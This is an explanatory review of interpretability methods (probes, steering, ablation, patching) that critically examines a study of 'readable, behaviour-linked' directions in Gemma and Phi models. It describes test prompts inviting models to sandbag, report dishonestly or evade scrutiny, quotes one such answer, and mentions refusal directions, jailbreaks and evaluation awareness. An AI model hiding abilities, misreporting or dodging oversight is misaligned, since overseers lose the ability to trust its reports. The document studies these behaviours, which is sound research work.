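# Testing whether interpretable directions in a language model checkpoint are readable and linked to behaviour

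## Directions inside a model and the tests applied to them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training sets the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers. When the model runs, it turns every piece of text into further long lists of numbers, which nobody designed and whose meaning is not obvious. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these lists represent, often by looking for directions in the space of possible lists, such as one that separates true statements from false ones, or one that separates requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. Developers could monitor such a direction to learn something the output does not show, or push the numbers along it to change what the model does. Each use needs its own evidence, because a direction can carry information that the model never uses, and an edit can change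 behaviour for reasons unrelated to the label someone gave the direction.

### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one activation per token, a list of numbers typically several thousand long. Most experiments work on the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block up to that layer (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks transform each token's activation separately. Anything in the input that affects the answer has to be in some token's residual stream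 at every layer (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024, *CausalGym*), which makes it the natural place to look for interpretable directions.

An activation h is a list of numbers, and a direction d is a list of the same length whose squared entries sum to 1. The coordinate of h along d is the dot product h·d, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each activation therefore has one coordinate along d, and a claim such as "this direction tracks truth" is about that number. Several directions span a subspace, the set of all activations that can be built by scaling and adding them.

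### Two ways to find a direction

Researchers usually start from two sets of labelled examples, for instance true and false statements, and record the activations. One method trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the predicted probability that the example belongs to class A. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b. Scaled to length 1, w is the direction. The other method needs no training. It averages the activations of each class, giving μ_A and μ_B, and subtracts:

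d = (μ_A − μ_B) / ‖μ_A − μ_B‖

The classifier and the difference of means can give different directions because activations within each class vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose one entry of the activation equals the class signal plus some noise, and another entry equals the same noise alone. The best classifier subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so it puts a large negative weight on an entry that carries no information about the class on its own. The difference of means ignores that entry because its average is the same in both classes. The classifier's direction is the right one for reading the class, but it is an odd choice for steering because a push along it also changes the noise entry for no reason.

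Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the best directions for probing and steering differ. In three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, they built a continuous family of directions running from a noise-corrected classifier to the plain difference of means, and scored each direction for both uses. To compare steering fairly, they scaled each direction so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by a set amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means than probing did, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They computed the directions with closed-form formulas, and they warn that the result may not hold for probes trained in the ordinary way.

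That caveat matters somewhat in practice. On a set of grammar tasks, Arora and colleagues found that trained probes were slightly better than mean differences at changing a model's next word. For Pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters, probes scored 3.66 on a log-odds scale and mean differences scored 3.17. A noise-corrected classifier scored 0.29, not far above the 0.03 of a random direction.

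### One checkpoint, one layer, one token

Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Training usually starts by producing a base model, which learns from a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, first by training it to imitate example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning) and then often by rewarding preferred answers. A direction found in one checkpoint may not have the same effect in the next, because a coordinate affects the output only through the weights of later layers, and those weights have changed.

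A direction found in a base model sometimes still works after post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A truth probe built on the base model classified statements about cities from the assistant's activations with 95.9% accuracy, against 94.7% for the assistant's own probe. The base model's refusal direction, however, had much less effect on the assistant than the assistant's own. Adding the base model's direction made the assistant refuse 8 of 100 harmless test prompts, while adding its own made it refuse all 100. On harmful prompts, removing the base model's direction cut refusals from 98% to 95%, while removing the assistant's own cut them to 1%.

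*Evaluation awareness* is an internal signal that a prompt looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions for this signal by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across three post-trained checkpoints of the open Olmo models, the cosine was at least 0.998. Between these checkpoints and the base model, it was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions have a cosine near 0, so 0.72 is a strong resemblance, although the directions are still 44 degrees apart.

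Token position matters as much. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to tell human-written from AI-written German texts in six base models and their post-trained versions, then applied each version's probes to the other. He measured the resulting loss in d′, the gap between the two classes' scores in standard deviations. On the tokens of the text itself, the average loss was at most 0.15 at any depth. On the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, it was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Many of the text-token probes were at ceiling, which makes their loss look smaller, but the loss was also small on short chat messages, which were harder to classify.

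The token that matters also changes with depth and training. Arora and colleagues traced how Pythia-1b comes to predict "any" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". In the finished model, the negation signal is at "that" in the early layers, at the auxiliary verb in the middle layers and at the main verb in the late layers. The route was shorter in earlier checkpoints. The auxiliary became important only around training step 2,000, and "that" around step 3,000.

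After fixing the checkpoint, layer and token, an experimenter must still choose the examples used to compute a direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrapped identical task texts in six framings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then computed a direction for each of the 36 pairings as a difference of mean activations. Two directions from the same pairing, computed on separate halves of the items, had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for two directions from different pairings. Part of any such direction therefore comes from the experimenter's wording.

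### Three edits

Experiments that change a model's behaviour mostly use one of three edits. In each, the experimenter alters an activation while the model runs, without changing the weights, and the later layers compute from the altered activation.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h → h + αd

Ablation removes whatever the activation has along the direction, leaving a coordinate of zero:

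h → h − (h·d)d

The third edit sets the coordinate to a chosen value c and leaves everything perpendicular to d alone:

h → h + (c − h·d)d

With c = 0 this is ablation. Often c is instead taken from a run on another input. For example, the coordinate from a sentence with a plural subject can be written into the run on the singular version. This keeps the coordinate within the range the model normally produces, which ablation may not do. If a coordinate usually lies between 5 and 9, abnormal behaviour at zero may occur because the value is unusual.

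The steering strength α has no universal scale. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per entry of about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so the same α could overwhelm Llama and have almost no effect on Gemma. They correct for this by multiplying the push by the length of the activation.

### A worked example with two numbers

In a hypothetical model, the activation has only two numbers. Every class A example has activation (2, 2) and every class B example has (−2, −2). The model answers "A" when the second number is positive and "B" when it is negative. No later step uses the first number.

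A probe on the first number alone classifies every example correctly, but changing that number does not change the answer. Setting it to −2 in a class A example makes the activation (−2, 2), which still gives "A". Setting it to minus a million also gives "A".

The difference of means is (4, 4), or (1, 1)/√2 at unit length. Along this direction, class A has coordinate 2√2, about 2.83, and class B has −2.83. Setting an A example's coordinate to −2.83 turns (2, 2) into (−2, −2) and flips the answer. The flip is due entirely to the change in the second number, but the edit's success doesn't show this, because editing the second number alone would also flip every example. Finding out which number matters requires editing the two separately.

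Steering along a perfect probe's direction can still push the model the wrong way. In this data, any direction (a, b) with a + b above zero is a perfect probe, including (3, −1)/√10. Pushing along that direction towards "A" lowers the second number, so a strong enough push turns an "A" answer into "B". This can also happen in real models. Laubrock cites work by Torop and colleagues in which steering along a direction that discriminates a concept promoted the opposite behaviour.

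*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a more misleading version of this example. Its toy network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The first number has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Replacing the coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value from another input x′ makes the network output x′, as if the edit had swapped the real signal. But the network carries that signal in the third number, which the edit leaves unchanged. The edit works because the difference in the disconnected number between the two inputs determines how far the dormant number moves, and that movement changes the output.

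The same three researchers found this illusion in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences that end by calling for one of two names. Swapping the activation of a whole feed-forward layer moved the model's preference between the names by −8%, slightly the wrong way. Swapping one optimised direction inside that layer moved it by 46.7%. A larger effect from one direction than from the whole layer is itself a warning sign. Removing the component of the direction with no route to the output should not change a genuine direction's effect, but here it reduced the effect to 13.5%. The researchers regard the residual stream as less prone to the illusion.

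### Flips and what they show

An observed flip is a difference in behaviour between two conditions when nobody has edited an activation. For example, a base model might answer a question wrongly and its post-trained successor answer it correctly. The coordinate along a direction may well have changed too, but post-training also changed other weights, so the coordinate's change could be a by-product rather than the cause of the new answer. An induced flip is one the experimenter causes by editing an activation while holding the checkpoint and the prompt fixed.

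*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places observation and intervention on different rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Observation supports claims of association, and intervention supports claims about the effects of that intervention. The paper's running example is refusal. If a probe predicts refusals from some layer, refusal can be decoded from that layer. If an edit at the layer changes refusals, the edit has that effect under the tested conditions. Neither result identifies *the* refusal mechanism or establishes that the edit will work on a new kind of jailbreak.

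The flip rate is the share of tested examples on which an edit produces an induced flip. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), which uses features from a sparse autoencoder to test a truth probe, counts a flip whenever the model's True/False answer differs from its unedited answer. An edit can move the model most of the way to a different answer without counting as a flip. In the GPT-2 case, the direction that moved the preference by 46.7% changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of examples. Studies therefore often report the shift in log-odds as well.

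A flip rate should be measured on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to find the direction. When each activation has several thousand entries and the training set has only a few hundred examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of that set, including a random one. Arora and colleagues used 400 examples per task to find directions and a separate 100 to test them. Choosing the best layer or strength on the test examples creates the same problem, so Sadeghi and Becker picked the best direction on one half of their test data and confirmed it on the other.

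An editing test also needs a matched control, which is the same edit along a random or unrelated direction at the same place and size. In the two-number model, a push of length 3 in a random direction flips a class A example about 27% of the time, so a flip rate of 25% along the tested direction would not be evidence that the direction matters. In 4,096 dimensions, a random push of the same length typically has a component of only about 0.05 along any given direction. Random controls in real models therefore tend to have very little effect, so beating them is a weaker test than beating an unrelated direction that the model does use.

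A method that searches directly for a direction with a large effect needs an even stricter test. Arora and colleagues tried one such method, distributed alignment search, on Pythia-1b, where it scored 10.74 compared with 3.66 for an ordinary probe. It also found effects in a checkpoint from before training began. After they subtracted each method's score on a task with arbitrary target words, such as "dog" in place of "he", distributed alignment search scored 3.34 and the probe scored 4.24.

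Strong edits can leave a model unable to write coherent text, and a changed answer is then weak evidence. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, score both the success of an edit and the coherence of the resulting text. They found that editing activations often reduced coherence and did worse than asking for the change in the prompt.

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if editing it alone produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. A direction can be sufficient without being necessary. If a model refuses whenever either of two coordinates is high, raising one is enough to cause refusal, but ablating that one does not stop refusal when the other is high. By contrast, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda, describes a small circuit linking "Nobel"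 and "Peace" in which corrupting any one of three components damaged the behaviour, so all three were necessary, yet restoring a single neuron was enough to bring it back.

Specificity means that the edit changes the target behaviour and little else. One measure of it is Sadeghi and Becker's fixed side effect, which is how far the edit moves the model's next-word probabilities, averaged over neutral sentences. They add that two edits with equal effects on neutral text may still disrupt a particular task by different amounts. In the two-number model, editing along the diagonal direction flips the answer but also changes the first number, so it would also change any other behaviour that depended on that number.

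### Readable by a classifier, readable by a person

A direction can be "readable" in two senses. It is decodable if a classifier can predict a label from the activation on unseen examples. It is describable if a person can say in words what its coordinate responds to or causes. A working truth probe shows that a direction is decodable, but the people who labelled the data supplied the word "truth", and the probe may track something that only correlates with it. Noël found that a direction containing no information about evaluation could account for much of the published evaluation-awareness scores, because the surface form of the test items revealed their classes.

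Researchers often have a language model write a description of a feature and then check whether the description predicts which new texts activate it. Joshi and colleagues class this as evidence of association, because it distinguishes texts that activate the feature from texts that don't but doesn't show whether the feature has any effect. They also cite work by Heap and colleagues in which such descriptions scored well on random structure. In a separate and smaller line of work, human readers try to describe a coordinate themselves.

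### Where the worry began

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe had found a property in the activations or had just learned the task itself. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates chat assistants, using part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag from the same set of 45, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%.

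The difference, called selectivity, was 4.5 points for the network and 26.0 for the linear probe. Accuracy on real tags alone would not have distinguished the two probes. Selectivity also changed which layer of ELMo looked better. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task gives each word a single tag, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. They argued that this makes the task purely one of memorisation and unlike language. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy.

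A selective probe can still find information that the model does not use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by deleting information from BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

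Deleting information about broad part-of-speech tags reduced BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% for the random control, so BERT was using that information. A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label. But deleting that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion reduced word prediction accuracy, though six is a small sample.

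The random control also revealed a limit of the method. Deleting grammatical dependency labels removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions and left word prediction accuracy at 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions already lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the damage came from the number of directions removed. The phrase-boundary result depends on the setting, because it comes from words that BERT could see in its input. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, which is how BERT mostly trains, deleting phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than the random controls did.

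## A Gemma checkpoint tested on 320 reviewed answers and 84 score flips

In *ATLAS*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2026) at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) studied a copy of Gemma 3 1B, a small open Google model, that they had trained on written principles. At checkpoint 2,250 they found a structure made of a few directions, which they describe as "readable, behaviour-linked". Their main evidence is that it captures 310 of 320 answers reviewed by people, including all 84 whose score flipped. They don't define "captures" or "flipped", so it is unclear how much this shows.

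### Training on written principles

The training method comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025). There, they attached a LoRA adapter, a set of small extra weight matrices, to Gemma. Training adjusts these matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so switching the adapter off gives back the original model exactly. They trained on 20,000 reasoning questions that had little to do with journalism. Each prompt included one of nine principles from the ABC's editorial policies, such as "Do not misrepresent any perspective". The model had to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another.

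The main reward was 1 if the tags were exactly right and 0 otherwise, whatever text they contained. A smaller reward and a related term in the training loss favoured answers that were more likely under the principle in their own prompt than under two other principles. A weak penalty limited how far the adapter could move the final layer's activations from their values with the adapter off, so training already constrained the on/off difference that the later paper analyses.

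The training changed Gemma's behaviour. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 38.1% to 50.2% by step 2,000, the last step the earlier paper covers. But the answers showed little trace of the particular principle in the prompt. Seneque and colleagues measured how well that principle could be identified from the answer, given a set of three, and got 0.094 nats out of a possible 1.10. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the right principle, compared with 33% for guessing.

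Format training alone also had a large effect. In a comparison run that rewarded only correct tags, the model's next-token probabilities moved twice as far from the original model's as in the run with principles (0.742 against 0.371 on one measure of distance). This is a problem for methods that subtract adapter-off activations from adapter-on ones, because the difference contains everything training changed, including formatting habits.

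### A structure defined by subtraction

To find the structure, Seneque and colleagues recorded activations for the same completion tokens twice, once with the adapter on and once with it off, and subtracted:

δ = h_on − h_off

Since both activations come from the same text, much of what they encode about its topic should cancel. Other researchers use similar subtractions to compare a fine-tuned model with its base. The differences were then sorted by whether the tokens fall in the reasoning, late in the reasoning, or in the answer. This structure comes from the reasoning tokens at checkpoint 2,250, and its label, "reason@checkpoint-2250", doesn't specify a layer.

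The paper calls this structure a chart, a geometry term for a map of one small region. Here, a chart is a subspace with a distribution of activations inside it. It can have up to six dimensions, with a target of covering 90% of the variance.

The chart has a looser "family" of related structures at other checkpoints and tokens. The family's average "support mass", a score for which the paper gives no formula, fell from 58.78 at checkpoint 1,500 to 45.09 at checkpoint 2,250, so the family was weaker at the checkpoint that supplies the headline result. In variants of the training run that used the same principles, the number of recoverable members fell from 11 to 6, and the family's core moved from the reasoning and answer tokens to the answer tokens alone. Overlap between checkpoints also poorly predicted which structures were useful. These results suggest that the structure is specific to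 a particular run and checkpoint.

### Angles, locations and controls

To decide whether a structure found elsewhere is the same one, the paper applies four kinds of test. The first two need some geometry.

Two subspaces can differ by several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace, until one subspace has no dimensions left. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one subspace, and the columns of V are the same for the other, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles.

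Seneque and colleagues require the mean angle to be at most 35° and the largest at most 70°, both for the fitted subspaces and for subspaces estimated directly from the data. For two single directions, an angle of 35° corresponds to a cosine of 0.82, which is far above chance.

Two sets of activations can share a subspace but lie in different parts of it, so the paper also tests whether their locations match, which it calls occupancy. It uses two measures. The first, a normalised squared Wasserstein distance with a limit of 0.55, is based on the smallest average squared distance that points in one set must move to match the other. The second, a normalised energy distance with a limit of 0.65, compares distances between points in different sets with distances between points in the same set.

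To test the link to behaviour, the paper uses the AUC and the difference in mean score between two groups of answers. It compares the results with those from random, orthogonal and other control subspaces.

If a structure passes on angles but fails on location, the paper calls the result "redistribution" and still counts it as positive. This is reasonable, since a related structure might appear in a shifted position. But it makes the claim that a structure recurs easier to support, because failing the location test only rules out the stronger claim that the two structures are identical.

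The paper uses this full set of tests outside Gemma. For Gemma itself, the main evidence is the two counts and a difference in Grassmann chordal distance. This distance combines the principal angles into one number, and its usual definition is

d = √(sin²θ₁ + sin²θ₂ + … + sin²θ_k)

where k is the number of dimensions. It is 0 for identical subspaces and √k for perpendicular ones. For example, two planes in ordinary space that meet at 30° share a line, so their angles are 0° and 30° and their distance is 0.5.

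### What counts as captured and what counts as a flip

Each row in the data is one answer to one prompt. The prompts come from two suites the group wrote. The first contains requests for help with harmful technical or political acts, such as deleting fraud alerts or postponing elections. The second contains prompts that invite the model to hide its abilities or report dishonestly, for instance by claiming an approval it never had. A good answer refuses or redirects the harmful requests and is honest in the reporting tasks. Each question also has a paraphrase and a harmless counterpart.

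The closest thing to a definition of a captured row is in an appendix on multiple-choice questions, where Seneque and colleagues check whether another model's answers fall inside the structure found in Gemma. An answer fails if its activations are too far from the structure's centre or its subspace is turned too far away. If the Gemma count works the same way, 310 answers passed both checks.

The paper uses "captured" elsewhere for tokens whose activations were recorded, so the ten missing rows may instead have had no usable reasoning tokens, perhaps because the model got the tags wrong. In that case, 310 of 320 would mostly measure formatting. The earlier training paper doesn't settle the question because it mentions neither captured rows nor score flips.

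A score flip is presumably an answer whose reviewed label differs between two conditions. In tests on the second model, the paper uses the term for labels that change when the prompt changes. On Gemma, the two conditions could be adapter on and adapter off, or adapters trained on two different sets of principles, but in either case the flips were observed rather than induced.

It is also unclear which way the answers flipped. The paper includes one pair of Gemma answers, to a prompt about a governor who wants to delay elections and remove external oversight. One answer came from an adapter trained on a control text called null-random. It was muddled and preferred "a more measured approach". The other came from an adapter trained on what the paper calls the informative constitution, whose label matches the higher-rated set of principles from the earlier work. It clearly supported the governor.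 The paper accurately presents this second answer as more coherent, but it is also the harmful one, so "behaviour-linked" does not necessarily mean linked to good behaviour.

The follow-up paper *Order Is Not Control* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2026) explains that the control, the null-random adapter, went through the same training with a weak, underspecified set of principles, and warns against treating it as inert. It is a good comparison for separating the effect of the principles from the effect of the tags and the reward, but *ATLAS* doesn't give its capture rate. If its structure also captured about 310 of 320 answers, we could learn little about the principles from that figure.

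### The ten missing rows

The structure captured all 84 flips, but it captures nearly every row. If the flips are among the 320 reviewed rows, as the paper implies but does not state, then 236 rows did not flip, and the structure captured 226 of those (95.8%). Flips would then make up 27.1% of captured rows and 26.3% of all rows, so knowing that a row is captured barely helps to predict whether it flipped.

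What is left is the fact that none of the ten missing rows was a flip. If those ten were a random draw from the 320, the probability of sparing every flip would be

C(236,10) / C(320,10) ≈ 0.045

where C(n,10) is the number of ways to choose ten rows from n. A random draw would contain 2.6 flips on average, so zero is mildly surprising. It would happen about once in 22 tries. A two-sided test, which also counts equally unlikely results with too many flips among the missing rows, gives about 7%. The result is also fragile. Had just one of the ten been a flip, a count that low or lower would occur by chance 21% of the time.

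Even the 4.5% figure assumes that the rows are independent. The suites include paraphrases of their questions, and if the reviewed rows do too, a model that fails on one wording of a question may well fail on the other. Flips and missing rows would then cluster, and the 320 rows would provide less evidence than 320 independent ones.

The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the structure because it did well on this count. Seneque and colleagues looked at several token spans and more than one checkpoint before choosing it. They fixed it before testing other models, but the choice could still have biased the Gemma counts. For example, if six independent candidates each had a 4.5% chance of sparing every flip, at least one would do so 24% of the time. A fresh set of Gemma answers, scored after the choice, would remove this doubt.

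The difference in chordal distance is harder to judge. Flipped rows moved 0.0385 further than the others on average, which is consistent with the paper's claim. But the paper gives no interval for this number, no spread within each group and no average distance to compare it with. It also doesn't specify which definition of chordal distance it uses or exactly which subspaces it compares.

If the definition above applies, the subspaces have six dimensions, and all six angles are near 35°, then 0.0385 corresponds to about one extra degree of rotation in each angle. That could still be a real effect if rows within a group vary very little, but the published figure isn't enough to tell.

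### Editing the structure on Gemma

Observed flips can't show whether the structure affects the answers, so Seneque and colleagues also tried an edit they call an exact patch. Patching usually means copying activations, or part of them, from one run into another. They compared patching the matched structure with patching its orthogonal complement (the directions outside the structure) and with a random patch.

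If the structure drove the behaviour, the matched patch should have moved the score and the other two should have done little. Instead, the matched patch changed the score by −0.0571 relative to no edit, a slight shift in the wrong direction. The orthogonal complement patch, which left the structure out, changed it by exactly the same amount, and the random patch changed it by 0.0.

The test was probably small. The paper doesn't state how many answers it used, but −0.0571 matches a net loss of two answers in 35. On the adapter trained with the null-random text, the matched patch scored +0.1667 against +0.03125 for the complement. The +0.1667 matches a net gain of one answer in six, and the paper dismisses it as a weak hint from a low count. A test of this size could easily miss a modest effect, and a structure can also matter only in combination with others, so the result doesn't show that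 the structure has no causal role. But the one experiment designed to support a causal role didn't support it.

Seneque and colleagues accept that the patch did not establish sufficiency. They suggest that a single patch is too narrow and that the broader family is the right unit. They may be right, but they had no successful edit of the family either. They describe a later bundle of edits on Gemma as "not cleanly sufficient".

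### Looking for the same structure in Phi

The paper's most striking number comes from another model, Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Seneque and colleagues used it without any adapter or further training. They put the text of the principles in the prompt instead, so the informative and null-random conditions differ only in the prompt text.

They limited the search in advance to six candidates: layers 23, 24 and 25, each with either the reasoning tokens or the late reasoning tokens. Using 64 reviewed answers, they ranked the candidates first by similarity to the Gemma structure and then by how well they separated the conditions. They chose layer 24 and the reasoning tokens, and fixed that choice before moving to a separate set of 32 answers from each condition. This protects the main Phi result from the selection problem that affects the Gemma counts. However, a corrected rerun changed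 which site ranked first, and parts of the paper still describe a late-reasoning site at layer 23.

On the new answers, the score separated the two conditions with an AUC of 0.984 (95% interval 0.952 to 1.000). None of the 21 control subspaces exceeded 0.669. A difference this large is very unlikely to be noise, even though the 32 answers per condition seem to come from only 16 questions, each worded two ways.

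Much of the score's separation between the two groups of answers could come from prompt wording alone, as with Noël's evaluation-awareness directions. The two groups followed different prompts, and the prompt text affects the activations directly, whether or not it affects the answer.

The reviewed labels allow a rough check. Over a slightly larger set of 48 answers per condition, the reviewer judged 43 acceptable with the informative principles and 32 with the null-random text. Suppose a score tracked perfectly whether an answer was acceptable and nothing else. Its AUC for telling the two conditions apart would be

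½ × (1 + 43/48 − 32/48) ≈ 0.61

because most answers were acceptable in both. The 32 answers per condition in the main test appear to be part of these 48, with the harmless counterparts left out. Even if all the excluded answers were the ones least helpful to the paper's case, the ceiling would rise only to 0.75.

An AUC of 0.984 is well above that, so the score must contain information about the condition beyond whether the answer was acceptable. The score might reflect some finer property of the answers, such as tone or the kind of argument, but the simplest explanation is that much of it reflects the text of the prompt.

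The control subspaces don't rule this out. Random and orthogonal subspaces were not chosen to separate these prompts, so they would do worse than a well-chosen one even if only wording mattered. A more demanding control would be a direction chosen in the same way to separate two texts that have no effect on behaviour. Another good test, which the paper does not report, would check whether the score predicts which of the 32 null-random answers were acceptable. Those answers all share the same prompt text about principles, so that text could not explain a success.

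It does report that, in a related multiple-choice experiment, the separation disappeared when the principles were removed from Phi's prompts. But without the principles the two conditions have the same prompts, so the separation would have disappeared under either explanation.

A second set of answers, 32 informative and 32 null-random, came from an evaluation of honesty and deception and gave a much weaker result at the same site. The AUC was 0.622, with an interval from 0.441 to 0.785, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. The score did not beat the strongest controls. The reviewer judged 30 of the informative answers acceptable and 22 of the null-random ones. Behaviour differed by about as much as in the main test, but the separation inside the model mostly disappeared. If the score measured good behaviour in general, the two results should have been closer.

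The geometric results for Phi are also mixed, because the angles passed but the location test failed. The Wasserstein measure was 1.72 to 1.78 for reasoning tokens and 1.02 to 1.07 for late reasoning tokens, above the limit of 0.55. Neighbouring layers compared with each other scored between 0.02 and 0.08, so the measure can detect a close match.

These distances compare the two prompt conditions at one site inside Phi, not Gemma with Phi. Comparing subspaces across two models whose activations have different lengths requires some mapping between them. Seneque and colleagues don't specify theirs, so it is unclear in what sense the structure in Phi is the one from Gemma.

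Attempts to change Phi's behaviour through the structure had little success. One bundle of edits produced a gain of 0.04, all from one rescued answer. In another comparison, 6 answers improved, 7 got worse and 11 stayed the same, and the random and orthogonal controls did no worse overall. Changing the prompt affected the internal measurements much more than the answers. It altered the structure's assigned role in 48% to 53% of rows but flipped the reviewed score in only 3% to 6%. The paper calls the structure "weakly behaviour-coupled" on Phi, which seems right.

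### One reviewer who could see the condition

The behavioural labels depend heavily on human judgement. An automatic rule labelled each answer by its opening word, such as "ALIGNED" or "SCHEMING". A reviewer then read the answers and changed 41 of the 64 labels in the main Phi test and 32 of the 64 in the second.

The automatic rule was clearly inadequate, so someone had to read the text. Relying on the opening words would have been worse. One answer began with "SCHEMING" but recommended giving a full and accurate picture, and another began with "ALIGNED" but advised playing down an ability to avoid scrutiny.

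One person made the final judgements, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. That person could also see which condition each answer came from and what label the automatic rule had given it. The reviewer did not see the continuous scores used to choose the site, which removes one possible source of bias. The most obvious source remains, because a reviewer who expects the informative principles to produce better answers may unintentionally give a doubtful answer the benefit of the doubt in one condition and not in the other.

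This could have mattered a lot, because the two conditions differ by only 11 acceptable answers (43 against 32). According to the paper, 25 of the labels on these answers were changed by hand, 17 of them in the scheming suite, which also accounts for most of the difference (23 of 24 acceptable against 15 of 24). If the reviewer leaned the same way on just five or six doubtful cases, that could explain about half the gap.

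Unblinded labels weaken the evidence that the prompts led to different behaviour. They don't explain the AUC of 0.984, because that test defines its two groups by prompt. Seneque and colleagues kept a record of every decision, so others could check the labels. Hiding the condition and adding a second reader would have taken little work for a few hundred short answers, and some other studies of model directions do check labels blind.

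It is unclear how far this applies to Gemma, because the paper describes the 320 rows as reviewed but details the review only for Phi. If the same procedure produced the Gemma labels, the 84 flips depend on one person's reading of each answer, and changing a few labels could put a flip among the ten missing rows.

### Where the structure fails to track behaviour

Multiple-choice questions gave the clearest negative result. With 256 answers per condition, eight times as many as in the main Phi test, the score had an AUC of 0.434, meaning it tended to rank the two conditions in the wrong order. Seneque and colleagues wondered whether they had searched the wrong tokens, so they repeated the search with the answer tokens included and got an AUC of 0.452. Neither score beat the random or orthogonal controls, and no sensible subset of the questions gave a positive result.

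The angles still passed in both versions, while the location test failed. The main Phi test produced the same combination, and the paper calls both results "structural correspondence with redistribution". Because the geometric verdict is the same whether the AUC is 0.984 or 0.434, it can't by itself be evidence of a link to behaviour.

A further check used Phi's activations without subtracting anything. Of 192 answers in the informative condition, 110 fell inside the structure from Gemma, compared with none of 192 in the null-random condition. Of the 274 answers that fell outside, 268 were too far from the centre and 6 were at too wide an angle. The prompts clearly moved Phi's activations to different places, but behaviour on this task did not separate in the expected direction.

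Seneque and colleagues also compared the structure with recordings from mouse frontal cortex and reported a mean AUC of 0.72 across five held-out mice. This comparison provides no evidence about whether the structure affects a language model's answers.

### How far "readable" and "behaviour-linked" hold

On Gemma, "readable" means that the researchers could find the structure again in most of the answers they looked at. This is a weaker claim than "decodable", and the paper reports no classifier tested on unseen answers for checkpoint 2,250. On Phi, the score is very accurate on new answers, but it predicts only which text was in the prompt.

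No one has shown that the structure can be described, either. Labels such as "reason" and "late reason" refer to token positions, not to what a high or low coordinate stands for. The study did not ask people to describe a coordinate or test whether a description predicted new cases.

The evidence supports "behaviour-linked" only in a weak sense. On Gemma, none of the ten missing rows flipped, and the flipped rows moved slightly more than the others. Both results fit an association between the structure and changed answers, but either could be luck or a by-product of how the researchers chose the structure. The edits on neither model support the stronger claim that changing the structure changes the answers. In the June follow-up, Seneque and colleagues still list control of behaviour by patching hidden activations among the results they have not established.

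## Directions that separate a fine-tuned model from its base

Seneque and colleagues found Gemma's structure by subtracting adapter-off activations from adapter-on ones. A similar subtraction gives much clearer results when the added training is narrow, meaning that all of it concerns one topic or one trick. The best evidence comes from "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to have a known peculiarity. They can then check whether a direction found by comparing the two checkpoints is related to that peculiarity. The "base" in these comparisons is the checkpoint that the added training started from, and it is often already a chat assistant.

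### Averaging the difference on unrelated text

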